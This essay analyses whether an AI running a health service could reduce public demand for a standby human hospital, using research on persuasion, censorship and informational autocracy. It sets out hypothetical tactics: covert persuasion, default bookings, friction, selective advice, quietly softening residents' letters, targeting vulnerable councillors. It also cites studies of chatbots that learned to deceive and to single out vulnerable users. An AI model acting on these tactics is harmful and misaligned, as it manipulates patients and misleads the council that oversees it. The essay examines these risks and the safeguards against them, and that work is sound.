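In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. The share of people a campaign persuades is therefore the share who receive its message multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it. An AI that persuades 21% of its listeners but reaches only 1% of the population persuades about 0.2% of the population.

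Most experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in them receives the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* makes the same point about AI persuasion research, most of which studies what the paper calls enforced exposure.

Zaller also argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are less likely to accept them, because they know more that helps them resist. The residents most willing to discuss the hospital with an AI are probably those who care most about it, and many of them will already have counterarguments.

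### The price of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of the first step. In their two survey experiments on 10,417 people, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. In the experiment with a follow-up, support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, and the researchers based their cost estimates on the 5-point effect.

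They then spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting members of the public to talk to the chatbot, and 55 people sent it at least one message. Including about five cents each for computing, a conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change, each changed vote costs $74. Two other ways of finding people were cheaper.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
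|---|---|---|
| Meta adverts | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta adverts offering $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website where people do paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The $53 figure is somewhat low because it includes all 102 people who sent the chatbot at least one message. Only 73 of them sent a second, and counting just those people brings the cost back up to about $73.

Nearly all of this money pays for attention. If the AI already had people's attention for free, a conversation would cost only five cents in computing, and one changed vote would cost about $1. Based on how quickly the effect of conversations fades, the AI would have to change an estimated 260,000 minds a year to keep 100,000 residents on its side. That would cost about $260,000 a year at $1 each, or about $19 million at $74 each, compared with $40 million for the hospital. The $19 million figure is too high, because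 the $74 already allows for five weeks of fade.

Persuasion looks cheaper than the hospital on price alone, but the AI can't buy enough conversations at that price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, fewer than 1% sent the chatbot two messages. If all 600,000 of the hospital's supporters saw the same advert, about 5,300 would have a conversation and about 265 would change their minds for good. With the 19% success rate of the best model in later experiments, about 1,000 would change their minds at first. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that showing the advert to 130 million adults across the United States would win about 57,000 votes.

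The AI could offer residents more than $1 to talk. If it changed minds in 19% of conversations, it could spend up to $29 per conversation before exceeding the break-even price of about $155 per changed mind. Many more residents would talk for $29 than for $1, but they would presumably wonder why the health service was paying them to discuss its competitor.

### Which assumptions favour the chatbot?

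Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per vote, so the chatbot seems cheaper. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of its laboratory effect each method keeps in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well a video from the experiment would work as a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was that it would keep 14% of its effect, and the lowest was 1%. In their comparison, they used the 1% estimate for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

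Both choices favour the chatbot. If the video kept 14% of its effect, advertising would cost about $7 per vote, a tenth of the chatbot's price. The researchers also assumed that a thousand views cost $50, based on what campaign professionals told them, but data from Google showed a price between $2.70 and $8.10. A university placed the Meta adverts and probably attracted more people than a political group would have.

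Other choices make the chatbot look less effective. The follow-up results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and each person had only one conversation with it. But a chatbot twice as persuasive would still cost $37 per vote.

Field experiments are the reason for choosing the lowest figure for advertising. In 2018, Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman drew on 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. A decision about a standby hospital is more like a ballot measure, so the AI's effect may be somewhat above zero.

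Still, if advertising loses 99% of its effect outside the laboratory, we should expect conversation to lose some too. If conversation kept only 14% of its effect, the chatbot's price would rise from $74 to more than $500 per vote, and persuading residents would probably cost more than running the hospital. The real loss is presumably smaller, because someone replying to a chatbot is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. Yet Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people who came through Meta engaged less than the survey-takers on Prolific.

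### Campaign texts in 2026

American campaigns have since tried the same thing by text message on a much larger scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", used them as a candidate. The agents record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

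Few voters reply to AI texts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 1%, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won so easily that the result can't show whether the texts helped.

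Tadepalli reports that one campaign in the November midterms got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. If the AI texted all 600,000 of the hospital's supporters and got the same response rate, about 10,000 would reply. Even if it persuaded 19% of them, that would be fewer than 2,000 people.

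Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the adverts had worked well, the polls would probably have overestimated the Democrats. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and AI-generated adverts can't answer a viewer's objections, so their failure is little evidence of how well AI persuades people in conversation.

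Foreign influence campaigns show how hard it can be to get people to see AI-written messages. OpenAI's first report on campaigns that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. The last point seems the least convincing, since most people join such studies for the money and don't choose the topic. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues similarly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon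 expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

One field experiment that seems to contradict all this fits Zaller's account rather well. University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, without telling its users. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the comments changed more minds than human ones did. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI's tactics, calls the experiment discontinued. People go to that forum to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so they have already taken Zaller's first step. The closest equivalent in the region would be a public consultation on the hospital, where residents turn up expecting to hear arguments. An AI that could take part under false names might do much better there than by text.

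### Why people resist what they do hear

People can see a message and still reject it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most people believe. They compare a new claim with what they already think, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has good intentions toward them. If the claim fails these checks, they keep their old view. Mercier thinks this is why propaganda and advertising often fail, and why they work best on people who were already inclined to agree.

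In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) accept that people are not gullible, and suggest that mass persuasion may be so difficult partly because people prefer strong arguments. Their results partly count against this. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could raise belief as well as lower it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative, and afterwards trusted AI more than people who had talked to the honest one.

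In the same experiments, telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the damage. People who had come to believe a theory put little of it into the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards, whereas people the AI had talked out of a theory wrote very different posts. Residents whom an AI misleads about the hospital might therefore pass on little of the false information to their friends.

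Mercier's checks seem to protect people more by making them ignore strangers than by helping them spot bad arguments once they are listening. That would explain why campaign texts fail while laboratory conversations succeed. It also suggests that an AI people already trust could persuade them with much less resistance.

Asking people to give up an option may also make them want it more. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people react this way when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, and he called it reactance. A resident who has never thought about the standby hospital may start to value it when she learns that the AI wants it closed. An open campaign could therefore raise demand for the hospital among the 400,000 residents who don't currently want it. Reactance can't have been very strong in Kalla's experiment, where open persuasion worked far better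 than covert persuasion. But the AI there was arguing about an economic policy and wasn't asking anyone to give up a choice of their own.

### Warnings

People also resist more when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a short warning could produce this effect. The warning said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. Participants then had at least three exchanges with an AI that was trying to change their views.

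The trial had two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions with each of the other 1,216. Across both, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Some participants in the second study also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, within the margin of error.

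The 48% figure may overstate the warning's effect. The warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points, roughly a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who received no warning moved on average. The two percentages probably differ because the analysis gives more weight to topics with precise estimates, where the changes seem to have been smaller. Orchinik and Rand caution that the 8.4 points are not a clean measure of persuasion, because the AI argued against each participant's starting view unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

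A region could add this kind of warning to every conversation about the hospital at almost no cost. If the warning halved the effect, the AI would need twice as many conversations to change each mind, which would double its cost per changed mind. If it cut the effect by a quarter, that cost would rise by a third. Neither increase would stop an AI that was paying $1 per changed mind, but either could matter to one that was close to breaking even.

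*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment in which 1,500 people talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The conversation was presented as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so people could have guessed that the chatbot meant to persuade them. Disclosing this intent still reduced the chatbot's effect.

Warnings seem to work less well on factual beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points when people were told this in advance, about 2 points less than when they weren't, a difference within the margin of error. The estimated probability that the AI kept at least half its effect despite the warning was 97% or more. Of all the changes tested, only taking away the AI's facts clearly weakened its effect.

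The disclosure in that experiment mentioned only the AI's intention, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning also gave people a reason to doubt its information. The subject probably matters too, as Orchinik and Rand suggest, because political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. A warning might therefore help the neighbour who values independence more than it helps the resident who worries about missed tumours. The resident's doubts concern a matter of fact, so good evidence could settle them whether or not she knows why the AI is presenting it. If the evidence is accurate, it isn't obvious that anyone should want to protect her from it.

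### An assistant that people already consult

Unlike a campaign, an assistant that people use every day doesn't have to interrupt them. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Millions of people now ask chatbots about elections, and some chatbots recommend candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). An AI that runs a health service would have even better access, since patients come to it with their most private worries and expect advice.

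This is the best reply to the argument from exposure, and it makes the $1 price look realistic. But the people in Kalla's experiment also used a chatbot regularly, and its covert arguments still hardly changed their views. The AI had their attention, but not on the policy, because it waited for them to raise the subject. Most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often.

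The AI could raise the subject itself, perhaps by ending every appointment with two sentences about the cost of the standby hospital. This would be less hidden than the covert arguments and less demanding than a full conversation. Kalla's results don't show how well it would work. If these remarks had even a quarter of the effect of an open conversation, making them once to each of the hospital's supporters would change about 31,000 minds. Repeating them at every appointment would also give supporters many more chances to notice a pattern.

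Patients may also give the AI a chance to persuade them by asking whether they need the hospital at all. Its answer would then depend on which sources it chose to cite. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that, in Georgia's 2026 Senate race, researchers found chatbots repeatedly returned to Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. Unlike a campaign, which can't be sure a chatbot will use its pages, the health AI could write the pages and then quote them itself.

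An AI assistant can strongly influence a choice that its user came to it for help with. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the assistant nearly tripled the rate at which people chose those books. But many residents have firm views about who should treat them, which few people have about a book they have never heard of. The result is therefore a better guide to how an AI might steer a patient's next booking than to whether it could make her want the hospital closed.

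### Do people argue less with an AI?

People may also resist an AI less than they resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

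Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to the opposing side when they believed an AI had written a political message, and more willing to share the message and look for further information.

However, Chen and colleagues had already run much the same comparison and found no difference in persuasiveness, either immediately or five weeks later. In their first experiment, a chatbot argued about tuition for immigrants, presenting itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. People may care less about when to exercise than about immigration, and so only bother to argue about exercise with a person who seems to care. The hospital is probably more like immigration in how much people care about it.

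Tomaino's explanation also depends on people believing the AI has no real opinion to defend. An AI that argues for closing the only alternative to itself looks much more like it has something to gain. Residents who noticed this might argue back as hard as they would with a salesman.

### Years instead of weeks

Eight weeks is short compared with the time an AI might run a health service, so the experiment could have missed an effect that builds up slowly. Whether it would build up depends on how quickly people return to their earlier views. Suppose the AI keeps persuading the hospital's supporters at the rate in Kalla's experiment, and those it persuades revert as quickly as people do after an open conversation. The number on its side would then level off at between 20,000 and 25,000, and support for the hospital would settle at about 58%. Even if the true effect were three times as large,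 the AI would never reach the 100,000 it needs.

If slow persuasion fades as slowly as the energy savings from the American home report programme, which shrank by only 10% to 20% a year, the AI would reach 100,000 in three to four years. There is some reason to expect this, since a view formed gradually over many ordinary conversations may feel more like one's own, but no experiment has tested whether such views last longer. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence, because how long the effect lasts determines whether it is harmless or large enough to reach 100,000.

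The experiment also covered only one economic policy. An AI that people consult about everything could argue on different days about the safety of its clinics, the cost of the hospital and the shortage of nurses. If each argument moved opinion by a point and the effects added up, ten arguments would move it by ten points. But the effects might not add up, because the residents persuaded by the argument about safety may be the same ones who would be persuaded by the argument about cost.

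Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive over long use, as people come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them, but note that this would be expensive. The expense is a serious obstacle for a political campaign, but the health service would already be paying for those years of conversation as part of treating its patients. Persuasion would add only the cost of a few extra sentences about the hospital.

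## Can demand be lowered without persuading anyone?

Persuading 100,000 residents is expensive mainly because the AI has to get their attention and then keep them persuaded. It could avoid both problems if residents stopped going to the standby hospital and eventually stopped thinking about it. They would not argue back, because they would never hear an argument for closing the hospital.

Lowering demand without persuading anyone is probably the most plausible version of the claim. The AI already makes thousands of small decisions about how patients book, wait and get advice, and many affect whether people go to the hospital. But these decisions can reduce use without reducing demand. The AI saves money this way only if residents eventually stop wanting the hospital, or if the council mistakes low use for low demand.

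### How use can fall without an argument

The easiest method is to change the default, meaning what happens when a person makes no choice. Suppose the standby hospital treats 50,000 patients a year, and 40,000 of them go there only because the booking system sends them. If the AI changes the system to book everyone at an AI clinic unless they ask for a human doctor, the hospital keeps only 10,000 patients. Its $40 million bill then comes to $4,000 per patient instead of $800, and a councillor who sees that figure may conclude that residents have lost interest, even though the AI hasn't changed their opinions. The AI also doesn't have to spend money renewing an effect that fades, because the default applies to every new booking.

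The AI can also make the hospital slightly harder to use. A longer form or a three-week wait would put off patients with only a mild preference for a human doctor, but not those who badly wanted one. An inspector might struggle to object, since a hospital with fewer patients does need fewer people to answer its phones.

Omission is even harder to notice. When a patient asks what to do about a sore knee, the AI can list three good treatments, all offered at its own clinics. Everything it tells her is true, and she has no particular reason to wonder what it left out.

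A patient who relies on the AI may also find it harder each year to switch to a human doctor, even if she wants one as much as ever. The AI has her medical history, and she may never have had to explain her symptoms to a stranger.

Finally, people's wants can adjust to what is on offer. A hospital with a six-month waiting list may be far enough out of reach for some residents to decide that they never wanted it. Sour grapes may therefore be useful even to an AI that can't close the hospital until demand has fallen.

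### Censorship by inconvenience

Internet censorship in China is the best-documented case of a powerful organisation using several of these methods at once. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) divides the methods into fear, friction and flooding. The government uses fear, meaning threats of punishment, mostly against journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. Flooding buries it under other material, including roughly 448 million distracting social media posts that government workers write each year.

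Roberts compares friction to a tax. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get round it with a virtual private network. Only about 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using one. When surveys asked people who knew the firewall could be bypassed why they didn't bypass it, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

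In an interview with Henry Farrell, Roberts counts rearranging search results as friction, and an AI does something similar when it decides which treatments to list first. Roberts explains in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that friction also makes people less aware of censorship and so avoids some of the backlash that repression can cause. In one survey of city residents, only half of internet users knew that the Firewall existed. An open campaign against the hospital might make residents value it more, but few people would see a longer form as a threat to their freedom.

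Residents might react if they noticed a pattern. In Roberts's experiments, people who came across censorship were less likely to support it afterwards. Friction also works badly on people who already use what it blocks. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, people in mainland China downloaded what Roberts believes were millions of VPNs, and use of other blocked sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia grew. Many more people used VPNs in the days after the 2015 Tianjin explosion. An AI that wanted to avoid this reaction would make its changes slowly and start with residents who had never been to the hospital.

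China can jail some of the people best placed to tell others what they are missing, whereas an AI that runs clinics can't jail a doctor for praising the hospital. China also has attractive domestic alternatives to many blocked sites, though good AI clinics might play the same role.

### Free access in Beijing

If friction were the only reason people didn't read foreign news, removing it should make them start. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this with university students in Beijing in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They recruited about 1,800 students in late 2015 and set aside the 331 who already had a way round the Firewall. A random two-thirds of the rest got a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool for bypassing it, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. A random two-thirds of the students, some with the tool and some without, also received four months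 of encouragement to read foreign news.

Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement ever activated it, while 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the tool didn't use it actively, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. So free access turned at most about 2% of students into regular readers.

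For the first two months of the encouragement, Chen and Yang sent students newsletters that introduced the blocked sites and pointed out that foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. Reading habits hardly changed. For the next two months, they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find through the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Among encouraged students who had activated the tool, time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week.

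The quizzes ended in March 2016, but the students kept reading. Over the following year, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week on the site, counting students who never activated the tool as zero. That is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged. When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Their trust in China's central government was about 21% lower than that of students who hadn't read the foreign news, and they were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad.

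Chen and Yang think demand was low mainly because students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Ignorance of censorship can't explain it, since fewer than 1% of students were unaware of it. Fear also seems a poor explanation, because a $2.50 prize would hardly have overcome it. But Chen and Yang can't rule out that the quizzes worked by forming a habit, or by getting students past the initial effort of trying something new.

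The results for students who had only free access suggest that if years of small obstacles left residents with a low opinion of the hospital, few of them might return even after the AI removed every obstacle. But the experiment doesn't show that obstacles have this effect, because it had no comparison group of students who hadn't lived with the Firewall.

The quizzes are more reassuring, since they raised demand for at most $10 in prizes per student. They also suggest that people need to try an alternative, not just hear about it. The newsletters had almost no effect, although they did what Yang recommended to the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look." So requiring the AI to mention the hospital would probably achieve less than offering a free check-up there. However, every encouraged student had received the newsletters before the quizzes began, which may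 have made the quizzes more effective.

Demand for foreign news may not spread far on its own. When a student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small to inform the whole student population unless many more students receive encouragement. They studied students at only two universities, most of them at one of the country's best, and about a quarter left the study before the final survey, so other people might respond differently.

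### When rulers prefer manipulation to force

Dictators can govern well enough to be popular, frighten people into obedience or manage what people know. Similarly, the AI can pay for the hospital, close it in open defiance of the mandate or keep residents from thinking about it.

Guriev and Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* (2019) argues that dictators increasingly manage information. Of those who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. Guriev and Treisman think the spread of higher education is one reason, because educated populations are harder to control with crude repression. Visible violence also undermines a ruler's reputation for competence.

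*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a ruler whose competence ordinary people can't observe directly. They judge it by their living standards and by what they hear, while a small informed elite knows the truth. An incompetent ruler can censor the elite or buy its silence, but the money comes out of what the ruler could have spent on living standards. The ruler also has to pay for propaganda and the police. If the ruler spends too much on hiding failure, the failure becomes more obvious.

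Whether manipulation is the ruler's best choice depends on the size of the informed elite and on how much better state media reach the public than independent media do. Guriev and Treisman conclude that the elite is generally too large to silence in highly modern countries, and that repression is more cost-effective in poor ones. Manipulation can work best in countries between the two.

The informed elite in the region would be its doctors and nurses, along with patients who had recently used both services. In a population of a million, that could easily be tens of thousands of people to silence, which is a lot. But the AI would have greater reach than any state broadcaster, since it talks to patients privately and knows what each one worries about.

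Guriev and Treisman also contrast these rulers, who try only to convince people that they are competent leaders, with Hitler and Stalin, who tried to change people's goals and values. Perhaps informational autocrats have found that beliefs are easier to change than values. If so, an AI would probably do better to convince residents that its clinics are excellent than to try to stop them caring about independence.

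This kind of control can fail, as it later did in Viktor Orbán's Hungary, one of Guriev and Treisman's examples. Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 after 16 years in power, and the opposition party Tisza won nearly 70% of the seats in parliament, according to Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026). Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) says the result revealed the limits of an informational autocracy.

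Two changes seem to have mattered most. The Elephant's *Viktor Orbán's election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) points to an economy that had barely grown since 2022, with the highest inflation in the European Union, and to an opposition that had united behind one challenger. Repeating the government's message no longer helped much. Social Europe's *Orbán's propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* reports that the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war, one of the government's main themes, fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

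Russia, another of the examples, moved in the opposite direction, from manipulation toward fear. In Meduza's *Putin's fear dictatorship* (2023), Treisman says it is now reasonable to classify the country as a fear dictatorship, though some manipulation continues. Guriev, writing for Project Syndicate, dates the change to the failure of Putin's plan for a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022.

In both countries, managing information worked for many years, until something went badly wrong. Demand for the hospital might follow the same course, staying low while the AI clinics did well and returning when they failed. Hungarians could act on their change of mind because the country still held elections, and residents would likewise need the hospital to still be there.

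### What AI systems learn from approval

An AI may learn to make people dependent on it from whatever its training rewards, even without a plan to do so. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a simulated media recommender learned by trial and error to make recommendations that changed its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) offered a partial remedy, estimating such changes before deployment and penalising the unwanted ones. Penalised systems kept users' preferences much closer to a standard the researchers had defined as safe. The users in both papers were simulated, so the results show that a learning system can find such a strategy, but not how well it would work on people.

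*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found something similar in language models. Chatbots trained to earn good ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

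If 2% of the hospital's 600,000 supporters were that vulnerable, the AI could manipulate only 12,000, far fewer than the 100,000 it needs. Targeting would be more dangerous in a closely divided council, where one or two susceptible members could decide the vote.

More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

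Less severe cases were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health and wellness, had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems. The health figure may partly reflect ordinary trust in expert advice, since Sharma and colleagues note that patients' relationships with human doctors carry the same kind of risk.

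Some people handed over their decisions very willingly. They asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, apparently sent them unchanged and came back for the next instruction. Some of the most dependent users asked whether they should shower or eat first. Users also rated conversations more positively than average when the risk was at least moderate. But when there were signs that users had gone against their values, ratings were well below average, often because the users regretted what they had done.

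These ratings suggest that a company could train a model to encourage dependence just by giving users what they like. To see whether ordinary training does this, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies and helps to train a chatbot, on 360 artificial prompts chosen to bring out disempowering replies. Picking its highest-scoring replies made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to push strongly towards the behaviour that Williams and Carroll produced, but it doesn't reliably prevent it either.

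Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over that period. They can't tell whether this was because the models changed, because people became more willing to confide in them or because different people were leaving ratings.

When an AI risked giving someone false beliefs, it usually did so through sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy) and rarely by making things up. A purely sycophantic AI would probably help the hospital, since it would tell the hospital's supporters that they were right. But people who enjoy its agreement may start consulting it first about everything, which would give it more chances to leave the hospital out of its advice.

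An AI that writes on people's behalf could also distort what the council hears. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft doesn't reflect her position, the authorities receive a different opinion from hers, even though she hasn't changed her mind. If residents asked the health AI to draft their letters about the hospital, it could make each letter a little milder than its sender intended. A council that judged demand by the letters it received would then think demand had fallen when it hadn't.

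Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user making value judgments that weren't their own. But their method could detect a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so it would miss most cases. Because they looked at each conversation separately, they also couldn't follow how one person's dependence developed. Their study is better evidence that some people hand decisions to an AI than that those people stop wanting alternatives.

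### Why low use is not low demand

The Beijing students valued access they hadn't bought, just as many Swedes who rarely pay cash dislike its decline. By the end of the experiment, encouragement had raised what the students would pay for uncensored internet by $1.05 a month, or 34%. This implies that they would have paid about $3 a month at the start, when none of them had a tool to access it, although some tools were free.

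The students also wanted access for different reasons. Nearly 21% of those who received the tool without encouragement intended to keep it, even though almost none used it to read foreign news. Chen and Yang suggest that they wanted Google, social media and entertainment. An AI that counted only visits to news sites would have missed this demand, just as a council that counts only operations would miss residents who want the hospital there in case they need it.

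The council can therefore prevent much of this by asking residents what they want instead of counting patients. In the booking example, the hospital lost four-fifths of its patients, but a survey would still have found 60% support. The AI would then have to wait for low use to change what people want, and no experiment shows whether that happens or how long it takes.

A goal-agnostic mandate would also give some protection, because serious obstacles lower its score. If a resident has eight kinds of care open to her, but a waiting list means she would succeed in seeing a human doctor only half the time, her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls from 3 bits to log₂ 7.25, or about 2.86. But a form that deters only people with a mild preference for a human doctor would hardly lower the score, which depends on whether she could see one if that were her goal. The AI could use such forms to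 turn away most of the hospital's patients without breaking the mandate, and save any costs that depend on the number of patients.

That would also weaken the hospital, because doctors need to treat patients to keep up their skills. The *New York Times* went on publishing whether or not anyone in Beijing read it, so students could start reading whenever they liked, but a hospital that nobody uses may not be able to treat people properly when they come back. If people return mainly in a crisis, as VPN users did after the Tianjin explosion, the hospital would face its highest demand when its doctors were most out of practice.

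The region could deal with both problems by paying people to use the hospital occasionally. Offering 100,000 residents $10 each to have their next routine check-up there would cost $1 million a year, or 2.5% of the hospital's bill. Residents would find out what the hospital was like, and the doctors would see more patients. Check-ups wouldn't keep a surgeon in practice, though, so the region would also have to send the hospital some of its operations.

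## How many people would have to change before an option lost its support?

So far, the standby hospital could close once fewer than half of residents wanted it, so the AI had to change about 100,000 minds. A stricter mandate could keep the hospital open as long as 10% of residents want it, and the AI would then have to change just over 500,000 minds. If one resident's support were enough to keep it open, the AI would have to change the minds of all 600,000 supporters.

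The stricter rules matter because people want the hospital for different reasons. Suppose 300,000 supporters distrust machines, 200,000 know someone who works at the hospital, and 100,000 want human doctors on religious grounds. An AI can write three arguments instead of one with almost no extra effort, but it may have no argument that overcomes religious belief or loyalty to a relative who works there. Under majority rule, it can ignore those people and persuade a third of the supporters who distrust machines. Under the 10% rule, it could persuade everyone in the two larger groups and still fail, because the 100,000 religious supporters would be enough to keep the hospital open. Having different reasons therefore makes people's wants harder to change mainly when the rule gives weight to those who are hardest to persuade.

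### One resident, a tenth or half

Even a very persuasive AI would struggle to convert everybody. If it converts each person independently with probability 0.99, its chance of converting all of *n* people is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 people and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Among the hospital's 600,000 supporters, it would miss about 6,000 on average. To have an even chance of missing nobody, its chance of failing with each person could be no more than about 1 in 870,000. It would also have to stop anyone from changing back.

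The 10% rule is less extreme but still very demanding. Suppose the AI has one open conversation a month with every supporter it hasn't currently persuaded, and persuades 19% of them each time, as the best model of 2025 did. If people stay persuaded for a little under five months on average, about 280,000 supporters would be persuaded at any one time. Support for the hospital would settle at about 32%, which is low enough to close it under majority rule but far above 10%. To get below 10%, the AI would need five or six conversations a month with each remaining supporter, and would have to keep persuading 19% of people who had already turned it down many times.

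Under majority rule, the outcome depends on the average shift in opinion. An option with 60% support is 10 points above half, so it would keep its majority after the 1-point shift that covert persuasion produced in Kalla's field experiment, but not after the 21-point shift from one open conversation. Even if only supporters change their minds, and 21% of them do, support falls to about 47%. The 10% rule would protect the hospital from either shift.

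Stricter rules cost more to follow. When support is at 10%, the annual bill of $40 million is $400 for each person who wants the hospital. If one supporter is enough, the region could spend $40 million a year on a single resident's wish. In a population of a million, somebody probably wants almost anything, so that rule would come close to ignoring demand. Requiring a set minority seems a better compromise, although somebody has to choose the percentage, and the AI could try to persuade the council to raise it.

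### When one AI talks to everyone

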